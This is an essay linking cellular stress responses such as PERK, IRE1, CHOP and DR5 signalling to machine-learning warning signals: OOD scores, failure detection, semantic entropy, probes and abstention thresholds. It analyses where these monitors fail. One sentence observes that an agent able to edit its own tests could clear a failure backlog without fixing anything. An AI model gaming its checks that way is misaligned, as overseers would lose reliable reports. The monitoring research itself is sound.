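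Animals need to be able to both slow protein production and restart it. According to Costa-Mattioli and Walter, mice whose eIF2 cannot accept the phosphate die after birth. Mice that lack both GADD34 and CReP do not survive at all, probably because protein production shuts down in the embryo.

Unlike Hsp70, which ends the Hsf1 alarm, GADD34 repairs nothing, so production can restart while the original problem is still there.

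### Stress without damage

These stages are hard to study with poisons because a poison damages the cell in several ways at once and the damage outlasts the poison. In *Optogenetic control of the integrated stress response reveals proportional encoding*, Batjargal, Zappa and colleagues (2022) instead used light to activate PKR. Clustering activates this protein, so they replaced the part of it that binds RNA with a protein that clusters under blue light. Under this light, human brain-tumour cells with the altered PKR went through the integrated stress response although nothing had damaged them.

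The team varied the brightness for just over ten hours and measured more than 10,000 cells. Phosphate on eIF2-alpha peaked within 30 minutes and had fallen back by four hours, although the light was still on. ATF4 peaked at about two hours. Brighter light made both peaks higher without changing their timing. CHOP, a transcription factor that promotes apoptosis, rose gradually, and faster under brighter light.

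In the team's mathematical model, GADD34 causes the fall in phosphate. Weakening of the sensor, PKR, may have contributed, because its clusters also shrank after their initial growth. Either way, the end of the signal did not show whether the "stress" had gone.

Over twelve hours of light, activity in one large group of genes peaked at four to six hours and then subsided. Another group changed slowly and levelled off at eight to ten hours, and its rising genes included many involved in apoptosis. Batjargal and colleagues interpret the early response as adaptation and the slow one as preparation for death.

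A slow build-up of this kind could work as a timer. Suppose that stress of strength *s* makes the cell produce CHOP at rate *s*, and that the cell breaks down a fraction δ of its CHOP every hour. Starting from none, the amount after *t* hours is

$$C(t) = \frac{s}{\delta}\left(1-e^{-\delta t}\right)$$

In this illustration, δ is 0.3 and the cell dies if *C* reaches 10. Under stress of strength 2, CHOP levels off at 6.7 and the cell survives indefinitely. Stress of strength 4 kills the cell after 4.6 hours, and strength 8 kills it after 1.6 hours. If the stress of strength 4 stops after three hours, CHOP peaks at 7.9, so the cell survives. Survival therefore depends on both the strength and the duration of the stress, even though the curve has the same shape at every strength.

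Batjargal and colleagues suggest that cells add up stress over time in their CHOP levels. Part of their evidence is that a smooth gradient of light across a dish produced a gradient of CHOP best described by a quadratic curve. This is weak support, because adding up stress over a fixed period should make CHOP rise linearly with brightness. The gradual accumulation of CHOP under steady light is better evidence.

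The orderly picture may also depend on the method. *Temporal control of the integrated stress response by a stochastic molecular switch* describes cells with a chronic virus infection, in which the response turns on and off repeatedly and partly at random. One cause is that PKR molecules help activate each other, a step that Batjargal and colleagues partly replaced with light. They also preserved and stained separate cells at each time point, so they could not have seen an individual cell switch back and forth.

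### A slowdown without the usual signal

In the standard account, eIF2B becomes less active because eIF2 has acquired a phosphate. Chen, Papadopoli and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity of the mammalian integrated stress response*, lowered eIF2B activity another way, by reducing production of the part that recharges eIF2 in mouse connective-tissue cells. They compared these cells with cells treated for an hour with thapsigargin, a poison that disrupts protein folding in the endoplasmic reticulum by upsetting its calcium supply.

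eIF2B activity fell by a similar amount in the poisoned cells and the cells short of eIF2B, and ATF4 rose by a similar amount in both. But protein production fell more in the poisoned cells. Cells left in the poison for longer also made GADD34 and CHOP, whereas the cells short of eIF2B made hardly any of either. Chen and colleagues call the response in the cells short of eIF2B the split integrated stress response. It slows protein production and adjusts the cell's metabolism, but largely lacks the usual off-switch and route to apoptosis.

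Cells also produce ATF4 differently in the two patterns. In mouse stem cells with the first decoy sequence disabled, low eIF2B activity no longer raised ATF4, but thapsigargin still did. The textbook explanation of the decoys therefore seems to fit the split response better than the ordinary stress response it was meant to explain.

A mutation that causes vanishing white matter disease, an inherited brain disorder, also produced the split pattern. Mouse stem cells with the mutation had adapted to this permanent fault and coped under ordinary conditions. But after 16 hours of reversible stress in the endoplasmic reticulum and 48 hours of recovery, their capacity to produce energy had dropped much further than that of normal cells.

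Maria Hatzoglou, who led the study, says in Lab Manager's *How Cells Respond to Stress Is More Nuanced than Previously Believed* that the response varies with the type, strength and length of the stress. The experiments mostly address type, since they compared different causes of low eIF2B activity rather than a range of strengths and durations. The evidence linking the split response to disease was also limited at first. *Prime editing links the split integrated stress response to pathogenic eIF2B mutations*, a follow-up study, reports that researchers had previously documented the response only in mouse stem cells with a single disease mutation.

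The review *The Janus framework of the integrated stress response* reports that the full sequence, from sensor to ATF4 to GADD34 to recovery, rarely appears in chronic human diseases.

### IRE1 fades while PERK persists

PERK also belongs to the unfolded protein response, which deals with misfolded proteins in the endoplasmic reticulum. Another sensor in this response, IRE1, cuts a piece out of the messenger RNA for a protein called XBP1. The edited version encodes a transcription factor that activates genes for folding and disposal. IRE1 also destroys certain other messenger RNAs. (A third sensor, ATF6, activates chaperone genes as well.)

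Misfolding activates PERK and IRE1 together, but if it persists, IRE1 activity fades while PERK activity continues. In *Divergent Effects of PERK and IRE1 Signaling on Cell Viability*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2009) tested whether this change affects cell survival. They engineered two lines of human embryonic kidney cells, one with a PERK that responded to a drug and the other with an IRE1 that responded to a different drug. This let them activate either sensor alone, without misfolding.

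After up to 48 hours of PERK activity, cultures had far fewer cells than untreated ones. The surviving cells shrank back and came loose from the dish, and the DNA-repair enzyme PARP had been cut into pieces, a standard sign of apoptosis. After the same duration of IRE1 activity, cultures had more cells than untreated ones, and PARP was intact. A disabled version of IRE1 did not increase the number of cells, so the drug itself was not responsible for the increase. All the cells that multiplied despite the PERK drug had lost the engineered gene.

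Lasting PERK activity can evidently kill cells whose proteins are healthy, but the form used in this experiment was unusually harsh. The cells switched on the gene for GADD34, yet the phosphate on eIF2-alpha stayed high, so the artificial PERK had overwhelmed the normal process for removing it. PERK also protects cells early on, and cells without it often cope worse with misfolded proteins. Lin and colleagues suggest that a short pause in protein production lightens the folding load, while a long one deprives the cell of proteins it needs and gives CHOP time to accumulate.

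The benefit of IRE1 is less certain. Smith, Wilburn and Belyy (2025), in *Direct optical activation of human IRE1 identifies unique patterns*, activated IRE1 with light in human bone-cancer cells and saw no significant change in growth after 24 or 72 hours. Their cells contained ten to a hundred times the natural amount of IRE1 on average, although 28% had too little to see under the microscope. The only finding common to both studies is that IRE1 activity alone did no obvious harm.

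### DR5 and the final check

The different time courses of PERK and IRE1 affect when a cell accumulates death receptor 5 (DR5), a protein that can start apoptosis. Lam, Marsters and colleagues (2020) describe the sequence in *Misfolded proteins bind and activate death receptor 5 to trigger apoptosis*. PERK signalling raises CHOP, which activates the gene for DR5. At first IRE1 destroys the resulting messenger RNA, so little DR5 appears. The cell has time to restore protein folding until prolonged PERK activity dampens IRE1, which stops the destruction and lets DR5 accumulate.

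This sequence explains how DR5 builds up in the cell, but not what activates it. DR5 usually sits on the cell's surface and responds to TRAIL, a signal protein from outside. In a cell with misfolded proteins, most new DR5 stays inside, where TRAIL can't reach it, but the cell can still die without TRAIL.

Lam and colleagues suspected that misfolded proteins themselves trigger apoptosis. They made human colon-cancer cells produce increasing amounts of fluorescently tagged myelin protein zero, a protein that helps insulate nerves. Small amounts reached the cell surface and caused no trouble. Large amounts built up inside the cells, and caspase 8, an enzyme that starts apoptosis, became active. When the team reduced the cells' DR5 beforehand, significantly fewer cells showed signs of apoptosis.

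When the researchers pulled the tagged protein out of the cells, DR5 and caspase 8 came with it. The material had two to three times as much caspase 8 activity as empty control beads, averaged over three repeats. The fluorescent tag alone pulled out neither protein. In a separate test, purified DR5 stuck to short protein fragments rich in oily amino acids, which a properly folded protein keeps hidden. Some of these fragments also made DR5 molecules assemble into groups, the form in which they activate caspase 8.

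In the most informative control, the team made cells produce extra CHOP, which raised DR5 to a similar level without misfolded protein. Far fewer cells died than when misfolded protein was present. Death therefore depended on both DR5, whose level reflects how long the stress has lasted, and misfolded protein still present to activate it. A threshold for CHOP alone, as in the timer example, is therefore too simple. Lam and colleagues describe DR5 as a late checkpoint on protein folding.

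Excess proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, fits this scheme less well than excess rhodopsin, a protein from the eye. It killed cells through DR5 about as effectively, but much less DR5 and caspase 8 activity was isolated along with it. Lam and colleagues suggest that the excess proinsulin made other proteins misfold, which then activated DR5.

### The point of no return

Experiments that switch on a stress signal without causing damage have produced conflicting results on whether the signal alone kills cells. It killed Lin and colleagues' cells, but Batjargal and colleagues saw no marked cell death in more than 16 hours of light. They suggest that cancer cells may suppress apoptosis, death may require real damage, or 16 hours may be too short. Yet *Optogenetics-enabled discovery of integrated stress response modulators* reports that clustering PKR with light kills cells, reliably enough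 for its researchers to screen 370,830 compounds for an effect on the response. These studies differ in cell type, duration and the strength of the artificial signal, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

Cells do seem to have a threshold for real damage. In *A Systems Biological View of Life-and-Death Decision*, Márton, Kurucz and colleagues (2017) gave human kidney cells two doses of thapsigargin for up to two hours. At the lower dose, CHOP appeared after 30 minutes, and active JNK, a death-promoting enzyme that IRE1 can activate, after 60. Both soon disappeared and the cells lived. At a hundred times that dose, both rose steeply and many cells died.

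About 40% of the cells were alive at the end of the higher dose, compared with more than 60% when the team had first silenced PERK. Silencing PERK also prolonged autophagy, in which a cell digests some of its own parts to stay alive, and left JNK active only briefly. This doesn't fit a simple division between a PERK branch that kills and an IRE1 branch that protects, because here IRE1 appears to contribute to death with PERK's help.

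In Márton and colleagues' mathematical model, PERK and IRE1 reinforce each other, and apoptosis is irreversible once it starts. The measurements suggest a threshold but don't show that crossing it is irreversible, because the cells stayed in the poison. Removing the stress at successive times and counting how many cells recover would test this more directly. The 40% also suggests that cells in the same dish have different thresholds, unless the survivors were just slower to die.

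Costa-Mattioli and Walter acknowledge that little is known about how the proteins made during the response together determine whether a cell lives. Nearly all the evidence on timing comes from tumour cells or long-established laboratory lines, which may die less readily than cells in a healthy body.

### Spores

Some bacteria have a clearer point of commitment. When the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* runs out of food, it first tries measures that use fewer resources, such as releasing enzymes to digest other material, swimming elsewhere, or killing neighbouring cells and feeding on what they release. If starvation continues, phosphate builds up on a protein called Spo0A, and high levels of the phosphate-carrying protein activate the genes for making a spore.

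The cell then divides close to one end. The larger compartment engulfs the smaller one, wraps it in protective layers and bursts, releasing the spore. The process takes around seven or eight hours. Before the dividing wall forms, the cell can go back to growing if food returns. Soon after the wall forms, the cell will finish the spore even when surrounded by nutrients.

A spore has almost no metabolism and can survive for years, through heat and dryness that would kill a growing cell. Its receptors still detect nutrients such as the amino acid alanine, which can end dormancy within minutes. Sporulation is therefore reversible for the lineage, although the larger compartment dies in the process.

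Even if its spore survives, a cell that starts forming it too early uses up its last reserves and misses any food that appears in the meantime, while its neighbours multiply. If it waits too long, it may not have enough energy to finish. In a starving population, some cells usually form spores while others hold off, which limits the loss whether conditions improve or worsen.

### Memory of earlier stress

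A cell that has recovered from stress may respond differently the next time. In *Transcriptional memory dampens heat shock responses in yeast* (Serrano-Quílez, Tejada-Colón and colleagues, 2025), yeast spent 20 minutes at 39°C and recovered for an hour at 30°C before a second heat shock. The second shock activated heat-response genes less strongly than a heat shock did in cells that had not been heated before.

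Leftover chaperones could explain some of this, but gene regulation also seems to contribute. Yeast lacking Mip6, a protein that binds messenger RNA, showed an even greater reduction. Mip6 also interacts with an enzyme that changes how tightly the cell packs its DNA.

Memory can also speed up a response. Yeast that has recently used the sugar galactose switches on the necessary genes faster when it is exposed to galactose again. Serrano-Quílez and colleagues list several mechanisms behind this kind of memory, including chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA and the anchoring of genes at pores in the nucleus, where they stay ready for use.

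The integrated stress response records past stress differently. In Batjargal and colleagues' model, GADD34 and its partner enzyme keep accumulating during a long stress and take hours to disappear, so they remove phosphate from eIF2-alpha faster when the next stress arrives. To test this, the team exposed cells to light for different lengths of time, let them recover for different periods, and then gave every group the same ten-minute pulse.

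Cells with a long first exposure and a short recovery barely responded to the pulse. After more than twelve hours of rest, the response was generally back to normal. Lingering sensor activity could not explain the result, because the altered PKR lost its own phosphates within minutes of the light going off, and the shortest recovery was two hours.

Batjargal and colleagues suggest that this memory may make cells more resilient, but they measured signal strength, not survival under a second real stress. With GADD34 left over, a cell would keep making proteins at nearly the normal rate through the second stress. That would help if the first response had left the cell with enough folding capacity, but would otherwise add to the damage.

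## What could an AI system sense in place of unfolded proteins?

A yeast cell can detect damage because unfolded proteins take up the Hsp70 that would otherwise hold Hsf1 inactive. A neural network has no comparable mechanism: it does the same arithmetic on an unfamiliar image as on a familiar one, and the output has the same form. Engineers who want a warning have to compute it from numbers inside the network or observe what happens after the network answers. Most research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors takes the first approach.

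### Three scores

An image classifier first turns the picture into a list of numbers called features, often several hundred. It then turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest logit as its answer. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a single score from some of these numbers and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold.

The oldest of the common scores uses the softmax function, which converts the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities:

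$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j}}$$

The score is the largest of these probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using it to detect out-of-distribution inputs and mistakes on ordinary inputs, because both tend to score lower than correct answers.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different summary of the same logits. In its simplest form, the energy of an input is

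$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j} e^{f_j}$$

Ordinary training tends to push down the energy of the training examples, so a high energy suggests a foreign input. Two made-up inputs to a two-class model show how the scores differ:

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 8) | 0.88 | −10.13 |
| (3, 1) | 0.88 | −3.13 |

Softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 2 in both rows. Energy also depends on how large the logits are. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. An image from the classifier's test set and a photograph of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

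They then set each detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average across six collections of foreign images, 51% also passed with softmax and 33% with energy. The usual overall measure is AUROC, here the probability that a detector ranks a random foreign input as more suspicious than a random familiar one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Energy had a slightly lower AUROC than softmax on two of the six collections.

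Energy does not identify the 60-kilogram sheep that the cat-dog classifier labeled a dog as unfamiliar. If the cat logit is 0 and the dog logit is the classifier's score, the sheep has an energy of −26 and a 10-kilogram dog has an energy of −1.3. Lower energy indicates a more familiar input, so the sheep counts as more familiar than the dog.

A third score, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the features instead of the logits. For an input with features *h*, it is

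$$M(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

Here μ_c is the average feature list of class *c*, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The formula measures the squared distance to the nearest class average, in units of the usual spread. The version in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) does this at every layer of the network and combines the results.

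With a single feature, the score is the squared distance from the class mean divided by the variance. Suppose that cats average 4 kilograms and dogs 12, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, these figures produce the classifier in the sheep example. The 10-kilogram dog scores 0.25 and the sheep 144, so this detector catches the sheep. But a lamb that weighs 12 kilograms scores zero, the same as a dog of average weight, so the detector misses it.

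### Strange features, unsure labels

The lamb example illustrates a general objection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas will not fix these detectors, because the scores do not measure the probability that an input came from outside the training distribution. A feature distance measures whether the input has produced unusual features, while softmax and energy scores measure, roughly, how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to choose.

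To show the problem with features, they trained a small network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on photographs of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, because it only had to distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks.

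Larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, have the same trouble to a lesser degree. For four of them, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from foreign features using examples of both. A real detector wouldn't have foreign examples in advance. On the harder foreign collections, even the oracle made errors on images that weren't in its training set. Li and colleagues treat the shortfall from an AUROC of 1 as irreducible error, meaning that no feature-based detector could remove it. That is a little too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate some images that a linear one can't, but the shortfall is a reasonable estimate of how much information the features lack.

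A second test examined information that the features do contain. The team kept only the main directions of variation in the combined familiar and foreign features, choosing the number of directions that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two vision transformers (a widely used type of network), closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But separating the useful information from irrelevant features required knowing what the foreign images looked like. Even then, in one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for one foreign collection made detection worse on two others.

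Label uncertainty can be high for familiar images and low for foreign ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly uncertain which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared these familiar but ambiguous images with foreign ones, the logit-based scores separated them with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Label uncertainty was also no higher for pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, than for ordinary images. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of the foreign ones.

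It might seem better to drop the classifier and model the familiar data directly, flagging whatever is improbable. Li and colleagues use two bell curves to explain why this also misses. Let familiar values have mean 0 and foreign values mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio of foreign to familiar probability at a value *x* is then

$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{foreign})}{p(x\mid \text{familiar})} = e^{2x-2}$$

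A value of −3 is about 29 times less common in the familiar data than a value of 1.5, so a detector based on rarity would flag −3 first. But −3 is about 3,000 times more likely under the familiar curve than under the foreign one, while 1.5 is 2.7 times more likely under the foreign curve. Rarity alone is not enough to determine where a value came from, because that also depends on what the alternatives are.

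### Bigger models, ensembles and an "anything else" class

Larger networks trained on more data learn more varied features, and Li and colleagues agree that this generally helps. But the improvement is slow on foreign images that resemble familiar ones. The largest model they tested, trained on an internet-scale collection, still had over 5% irreducible error on such images, and the best practical detector performed well below the oracle.

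Another popular remedy is to train several copies of a model separately, as an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as the warning. This disagreement reflects how much about the model the training data leaves undetermined. As familiar data accumulates, the copies converge and the warning fades, although foreign inputs are as common as before. Li and colleagues showed this with a related method, which tracks the uncertainty in a network's last layer and got worse at detecting foreign inputs as they added training data. The argument is weaker for whole networks, because two large networks can agree on all the training data and still differ elsewhere.

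Adding a class for everything else also didn't help much. The team trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network learned to put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. Training a model to be unsure about a large set of outliers improved detection on most of the collections of new classes, but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

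Knowledge from outside the task does help. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that has learned to match images with text. The method searches a large word list for the concepts that appear in the familiar images, treats the other words as foreign, and scores a new image by how much of its similarity falls on the familiar words. With ImageNet as the familiar set, its AUROC averaged 94.6% over six foreign collections chosen to overlap little with ImageNet.

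This partly answers Li and colleagues. CLIP can tell a dog from a cat because it was trained on captions for both, so it avoids the airplane-cat-truck problem. But this changes the task, because dogs are not foreign to CLIP. The detector establishes that an image falls outside a list of subjects, which is often what an engineer wants to know, but it needs a model that can already recognize the foreign subject. The average also makes the detector look better than it is in practice, since a quarter of the foreign images still got through at the usual 95% threshold.

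### Predicting mistakes instead of novelty

A good reply to all this is that people running a system care whether its predictions are correct, wherever the inputs came from. A driving system trained in sunshine might correctly identify a pedestrian in fog and miss one on a sunny day, and only the miss is a problem. *TrustLoRA* (2025) argues on these grounds that a detector should sort predictions by whether they are correct, a task known as failure detection. Lin and colleagues describe a general move in this direction. Even Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that copes with a mild shift to one that flags it.

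Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 20 of the scores on this new target, using ImageNet classifiers under 77 kinds of shift. Most of the shifts were corruptions such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The rest were a set of difficult natural photographs and a set of drawings and other renditions. This table gives the AUROC for three of the networks, averaged over the shifts. AUROC here is the probability that a random correct answer gets a better score than a random wrong one.

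| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Energy | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| CANARY (Shin and Kim's method) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The 2016 score beats both later scores on every network. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance is worse than chance, which means the wrong answers tended to lie closer to a class average than the right ones.

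Shin and Kim attribute this to training, which concentrates the information that separates the classes in the features the final stage uses. A distance between features therefore mostly repeats what the softmax probability already contains. Their method removes the main directions of variation, measures how unusual the remainder is for the predicted class, and combines the result with softmax. On their main measure, it equalled or beat softmax alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, though usually by a small margin. They acknowledge that it cannot catch a shifted input that is typical of the wrong class, so it would miss the 12-kilogram lamb.

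Other recent work supports this. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassifications in both network types it tested, whereas the best novelty detector depended on the network and the size of the shift. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for novelty were worse at predicting errors. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have rarely found an elaborate score that beats the simple ones, but a benchmark on medical images under shift found no single best score. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested only unshifted images and found that confidence matched or beat feature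 distance.

A system in use faces both problems, errors on familiar subjects and subjects it has never seen. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on a mixture of familiar and foreign images, and accepted an answer only if it passed two thresholds, one on softmax and one on a novelty score. The paper reports F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards accepting correct answers and penalises accepting anything else. For a classifier of everyday objects, adding the best novelty score raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 when the foreign images were very different from the familiar ones, such as handwritten digits. When they were similar, F1 rose only from 67.4 to 67.7. Even these gains are slightly overstated, because F1 is calculated using the best pair of thresholds in hindsight, so adding a second score can never lower it.

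The reply is half right. Errors are the better target, and a signal that takes very little compute predicts them fairly well under the kinds of shift that researchers have tested. But with an AUROC of 0.85, when comparing a wrong answer with a right one, it rates the wrong one as more reliable about one time in seven. Like any monitor that uses only the inputs, these scores also miss pure concept drift.

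### Repeated answers and internal activations

A language model that writes free text has no short list of classes to choose from. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, but these probabilities mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "the French capital" are different strings with the same meaning.

Semantic entropy gets around this by sampling. The system asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes

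$$SE = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

where p_m is the share of answers with meaning *m*. A common rule puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. Ten differently worded answers that all mean Paris give an entropy of zero. Five for Paris, three for Lyon and two for Marseille give 1.03.

The measure is also zero when all ten answers mean Lyon, so it detects errors that vary between attempts, as guesses do, but misses an error that the model makes every time. This matters because *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as a model stating incorrect facts with high confidence. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of samples.

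A probe is cheaper. It is a small classifier, often a linear one, which takes the model's internal activations *h* while it answers and estimates the chance that the answer is wrong:

$$p(\text{wrong}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Engineers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to answers they have marked right or wrong. The probe then needs only the activations from a single pass, and it can in principle detect signs of error that never appear in the text.

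Both methods are weakest on new subjects. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can fail under distribution shift like any other classifier, and a probe trained on one type of question often does much worse on another. Li and colleagues' work shows how this can happen. The oracle they trained on image features was itself a linear probe, and they found that the best features for one foreign collection were the wrong ones for others. Semantic entropy has no trained weights that could become outdated, but it relies on the model becoming inconsistent on subjects it doesn't know well, which isn't guaranteed.

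One of Li and colleagues' tests illustrates how little a language model's uncertainty can rise on unfamiliar inputs. They used BART, an older model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which it did with 96% accuracy. They then gave it sentence pairs from two other collections. At the threshold that passed 95% of familiar pairs, scores based on the model's uncertainty passed at least 95% of one new collection and 92% of the other. The first collection poses the same task with different sentences, so many of the model's answers may well have been correct, and passing those pairs would then be no failure. The high pass rate is more worrying for the second collection, which poses a different task, judging whether a sentence answers a question.

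### Anomaly detectors small enough for a cell

*Circuit Design in Biology and Machine Learning. II. Anomaly Detection* (Frank, 2025) applies ideas from machine learning to cells. A circuit can recognise a specific danger signal, or it can keep a record of what is normal and react to any departure from it. Few biologists have looked for the second kind of circuit in cells, and Frank asks how small one could be.

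One of the designs needs only a receptor that the same input both stimulates and represses. With the right balance, its output is lowest at the usual input level, u\*, and rises on either side. To keep up with changing conditions, u\* follows the current input *u*:

$$\frac{du^*}{dt} = \lambda\,(u-u^*)$$

A cell could do this with a molecule that it makes in proportion to the input and breaks down at a steady rate. In Frank's simulation, the circuit responded clearly to sudden jumps of 5% in a noisy signal.

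A moving baseline can miss slow drift, in machines as well as in cells. If the input rises steadily at a rate *r*, the baseline ends up trailing it by a constant r/λ, so a slow enough drift never triggers a response, however far it goes. Unlike this circuit, which stops responding when the current input resembles recent input, Hsf1 switches off when the cell has spare chaperones.

Frank also shows that combining weak sensors can make anomalies much easier to detect. In one example, typical inputs average 100 and anomalous ones 120, both with a standard deviation of 40, so a single reading gives an AUROC of only 0.64. Averaging 16 independent readings raises it to 0.92, and averaging 64 raises it to 0.998. If each sensor reports only whether its input is above a threshold, which is easier for a cell to do, the figures fall slightly, to 0.87 and 0.99. On a standard dataset of computer-network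 attacks, four yes-or-no sensors reached 0.92. Frank used network records because no comparable biological dataset exists, so the work shows what small circuits could do but not whether cells contain them.

The gain depends on how independent the signals are. Scores computed from one network's features and logits are far from independent, which is why Shin and Kim gained so little by adding a second score to softmax. A detector should therefore gain more from information that comes from outside the network.

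### Sensing damage instead of strangeness

Hsf1 would be a poor novelty detector. A chemical new to yeast activates it if the chemical unfolds proteins, but not if the chemical is harmless. The bacterial messenger RNA that melts in heat is closer to an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, since it responds to a condition that usually causes damage. Softmax and semantic entropy correspond to neither, because they measure uncertainty in the system's own response.

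The nearest machine equivalents of an unfolded protein are the bad consequences of an output. For example, a program may fail its tests, a tool may return an error because the model requested a file that doesn't exist, or a robot arm may end up two centimetres from where its controller predicted. These signals can occur even when the input looks normal and the model's confidence is high.

| Signal | What it reflects | When it arrives | What it misses |
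|---|---|---|---|
| Free Hsp70 in yeast | Spare capacity for repair | Within minutes | Damage that Hsp70 does not bind |
| Softmax probability | Hesitation between known labels | With the answer | Confident errors |
| Mahalanobis distance | Unusual features | With the answer | New things with familiar features |
| Semantic entropy | Answers that change in meaning | After several more answers | Errors the model repeats every time |
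| Probe | Activations that accompanied past errors | With the answer | Unfamiliar kinds of error |
| Failed check or tool error | An output that did not work | Usually soon after the answer | Whatever the check does not cover |
| Later measurement | A prediction that did not come true | Hours to years later | Cases that nobody follows up |

Later measurements are the only signal in the table that can reveal pure concept drift. In the Michigan case, a monitor that compared each sepsis alert with the patient's eventual diagnosis could have detected that the relationship between fever and sepsis had changed. This signal can still mislead, because treatment changes the outcome. A patient who gets antibiotics after an alert may never develop sepsis, which makes a correct alert look false.

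A count of failed checks still differs from what Hsf1 senses, which is damage relative to the capacity to deal with it. A backlog comes closer. Let *F* be the number of new failures in an hour and *R* the number that the system, or the people who supervise it, can put right:

$$B_{\text{next}} = \max(0,\; B + F - R)$$

With 30 failures an hour and capacity to handle 40, the backlog stays at zero and no alarm is needed. At 50 failures an hour, it grows by 10 every hour. It grows just as fast if failures stay at 30 and capacity drops to 20, perhaps because half the reviewers have gone home. Hsf1 likewise responded to lost capacity when the decoy tied up Hsp70. The backlog can also mislead. A network outage produces tool errors that have nothing to do with the model, and an agent that can edit its own tests can clear the backlog without fixing anything.

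AI systems mostly lack a general mark of damage like the one cells use. Unfolded proteins expose oily stretches, which let one chaperone recognise thousands of different damaged proteins. A false sentence has no such feature and can look exactly like a true one. Formal checks come closest to a general mark, since a proof checker can reject an invalid step in any branch of mathematics, but they cover only work that someone can state formally. For medical advice or a meeting summary, evidence of an error may arrive late or never, and a score computed along with the answer may be the only warning available at the time.

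*E. coli* handles a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy by combining its RNA thermometer with the chaperone loop. An AI system could likewise become more cautious as soon as its OOD score rises, then use failed checks to judge whether the caution was justified, provided that enough of its outputs are checked.

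## When should an AI system decline to answer or act?

A warning score helps only if the system behaves differently when the score changes. The simplest change is to abstain, which means declining to answer or act, including by asking for clarification. An abstaining system makes fewer errors but also does less of the work people want, so someone has to decide how likely success must be before the system proceeds.

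### Chow's rule

The usual starting point is a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow worked out in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs *d*, which lies between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the probability that the system's best answer is right. Answering then costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining costs *d* regardless of *p*. Answering is the cheaper choice, or at least no worse, when

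$$1-p \le d, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p \ge 1-d$$

If having a clerk check a doubtful character costs a fifth as much as a misreading, *d* is 0.2, and the machine should answer whenever it is at least 80% likely to be right. The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong answer is compared with declining to answer. A film recommender can answer almost everything because a bad suggestion does little harm, while a system that suggests drug doses needs a threshold close to 1.

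A higher threshold lowers the answer rate, the share of cases in which the system answers, and usually lowers the share of wrong answers too. For a simple example, take a system that answers yes-or-no questions. Its confidence is spread evenly between 0.5, a coin toss, and 1. Suppose also that the confidence is accurate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the system answers only when its confidence is at least *t*, then

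$$\text{answer rate} = 2(1-t), \qquad \text{error among answers} = \frac{1-t}{2}$$

The last column of the table gives the average cost per question when *d* is 0.2.

| Threshold, t | Answer rate | Error among answers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 70% | 17.5% | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 40% | 10% | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.18 |
| Never answer | 0% | none | 0.20 |

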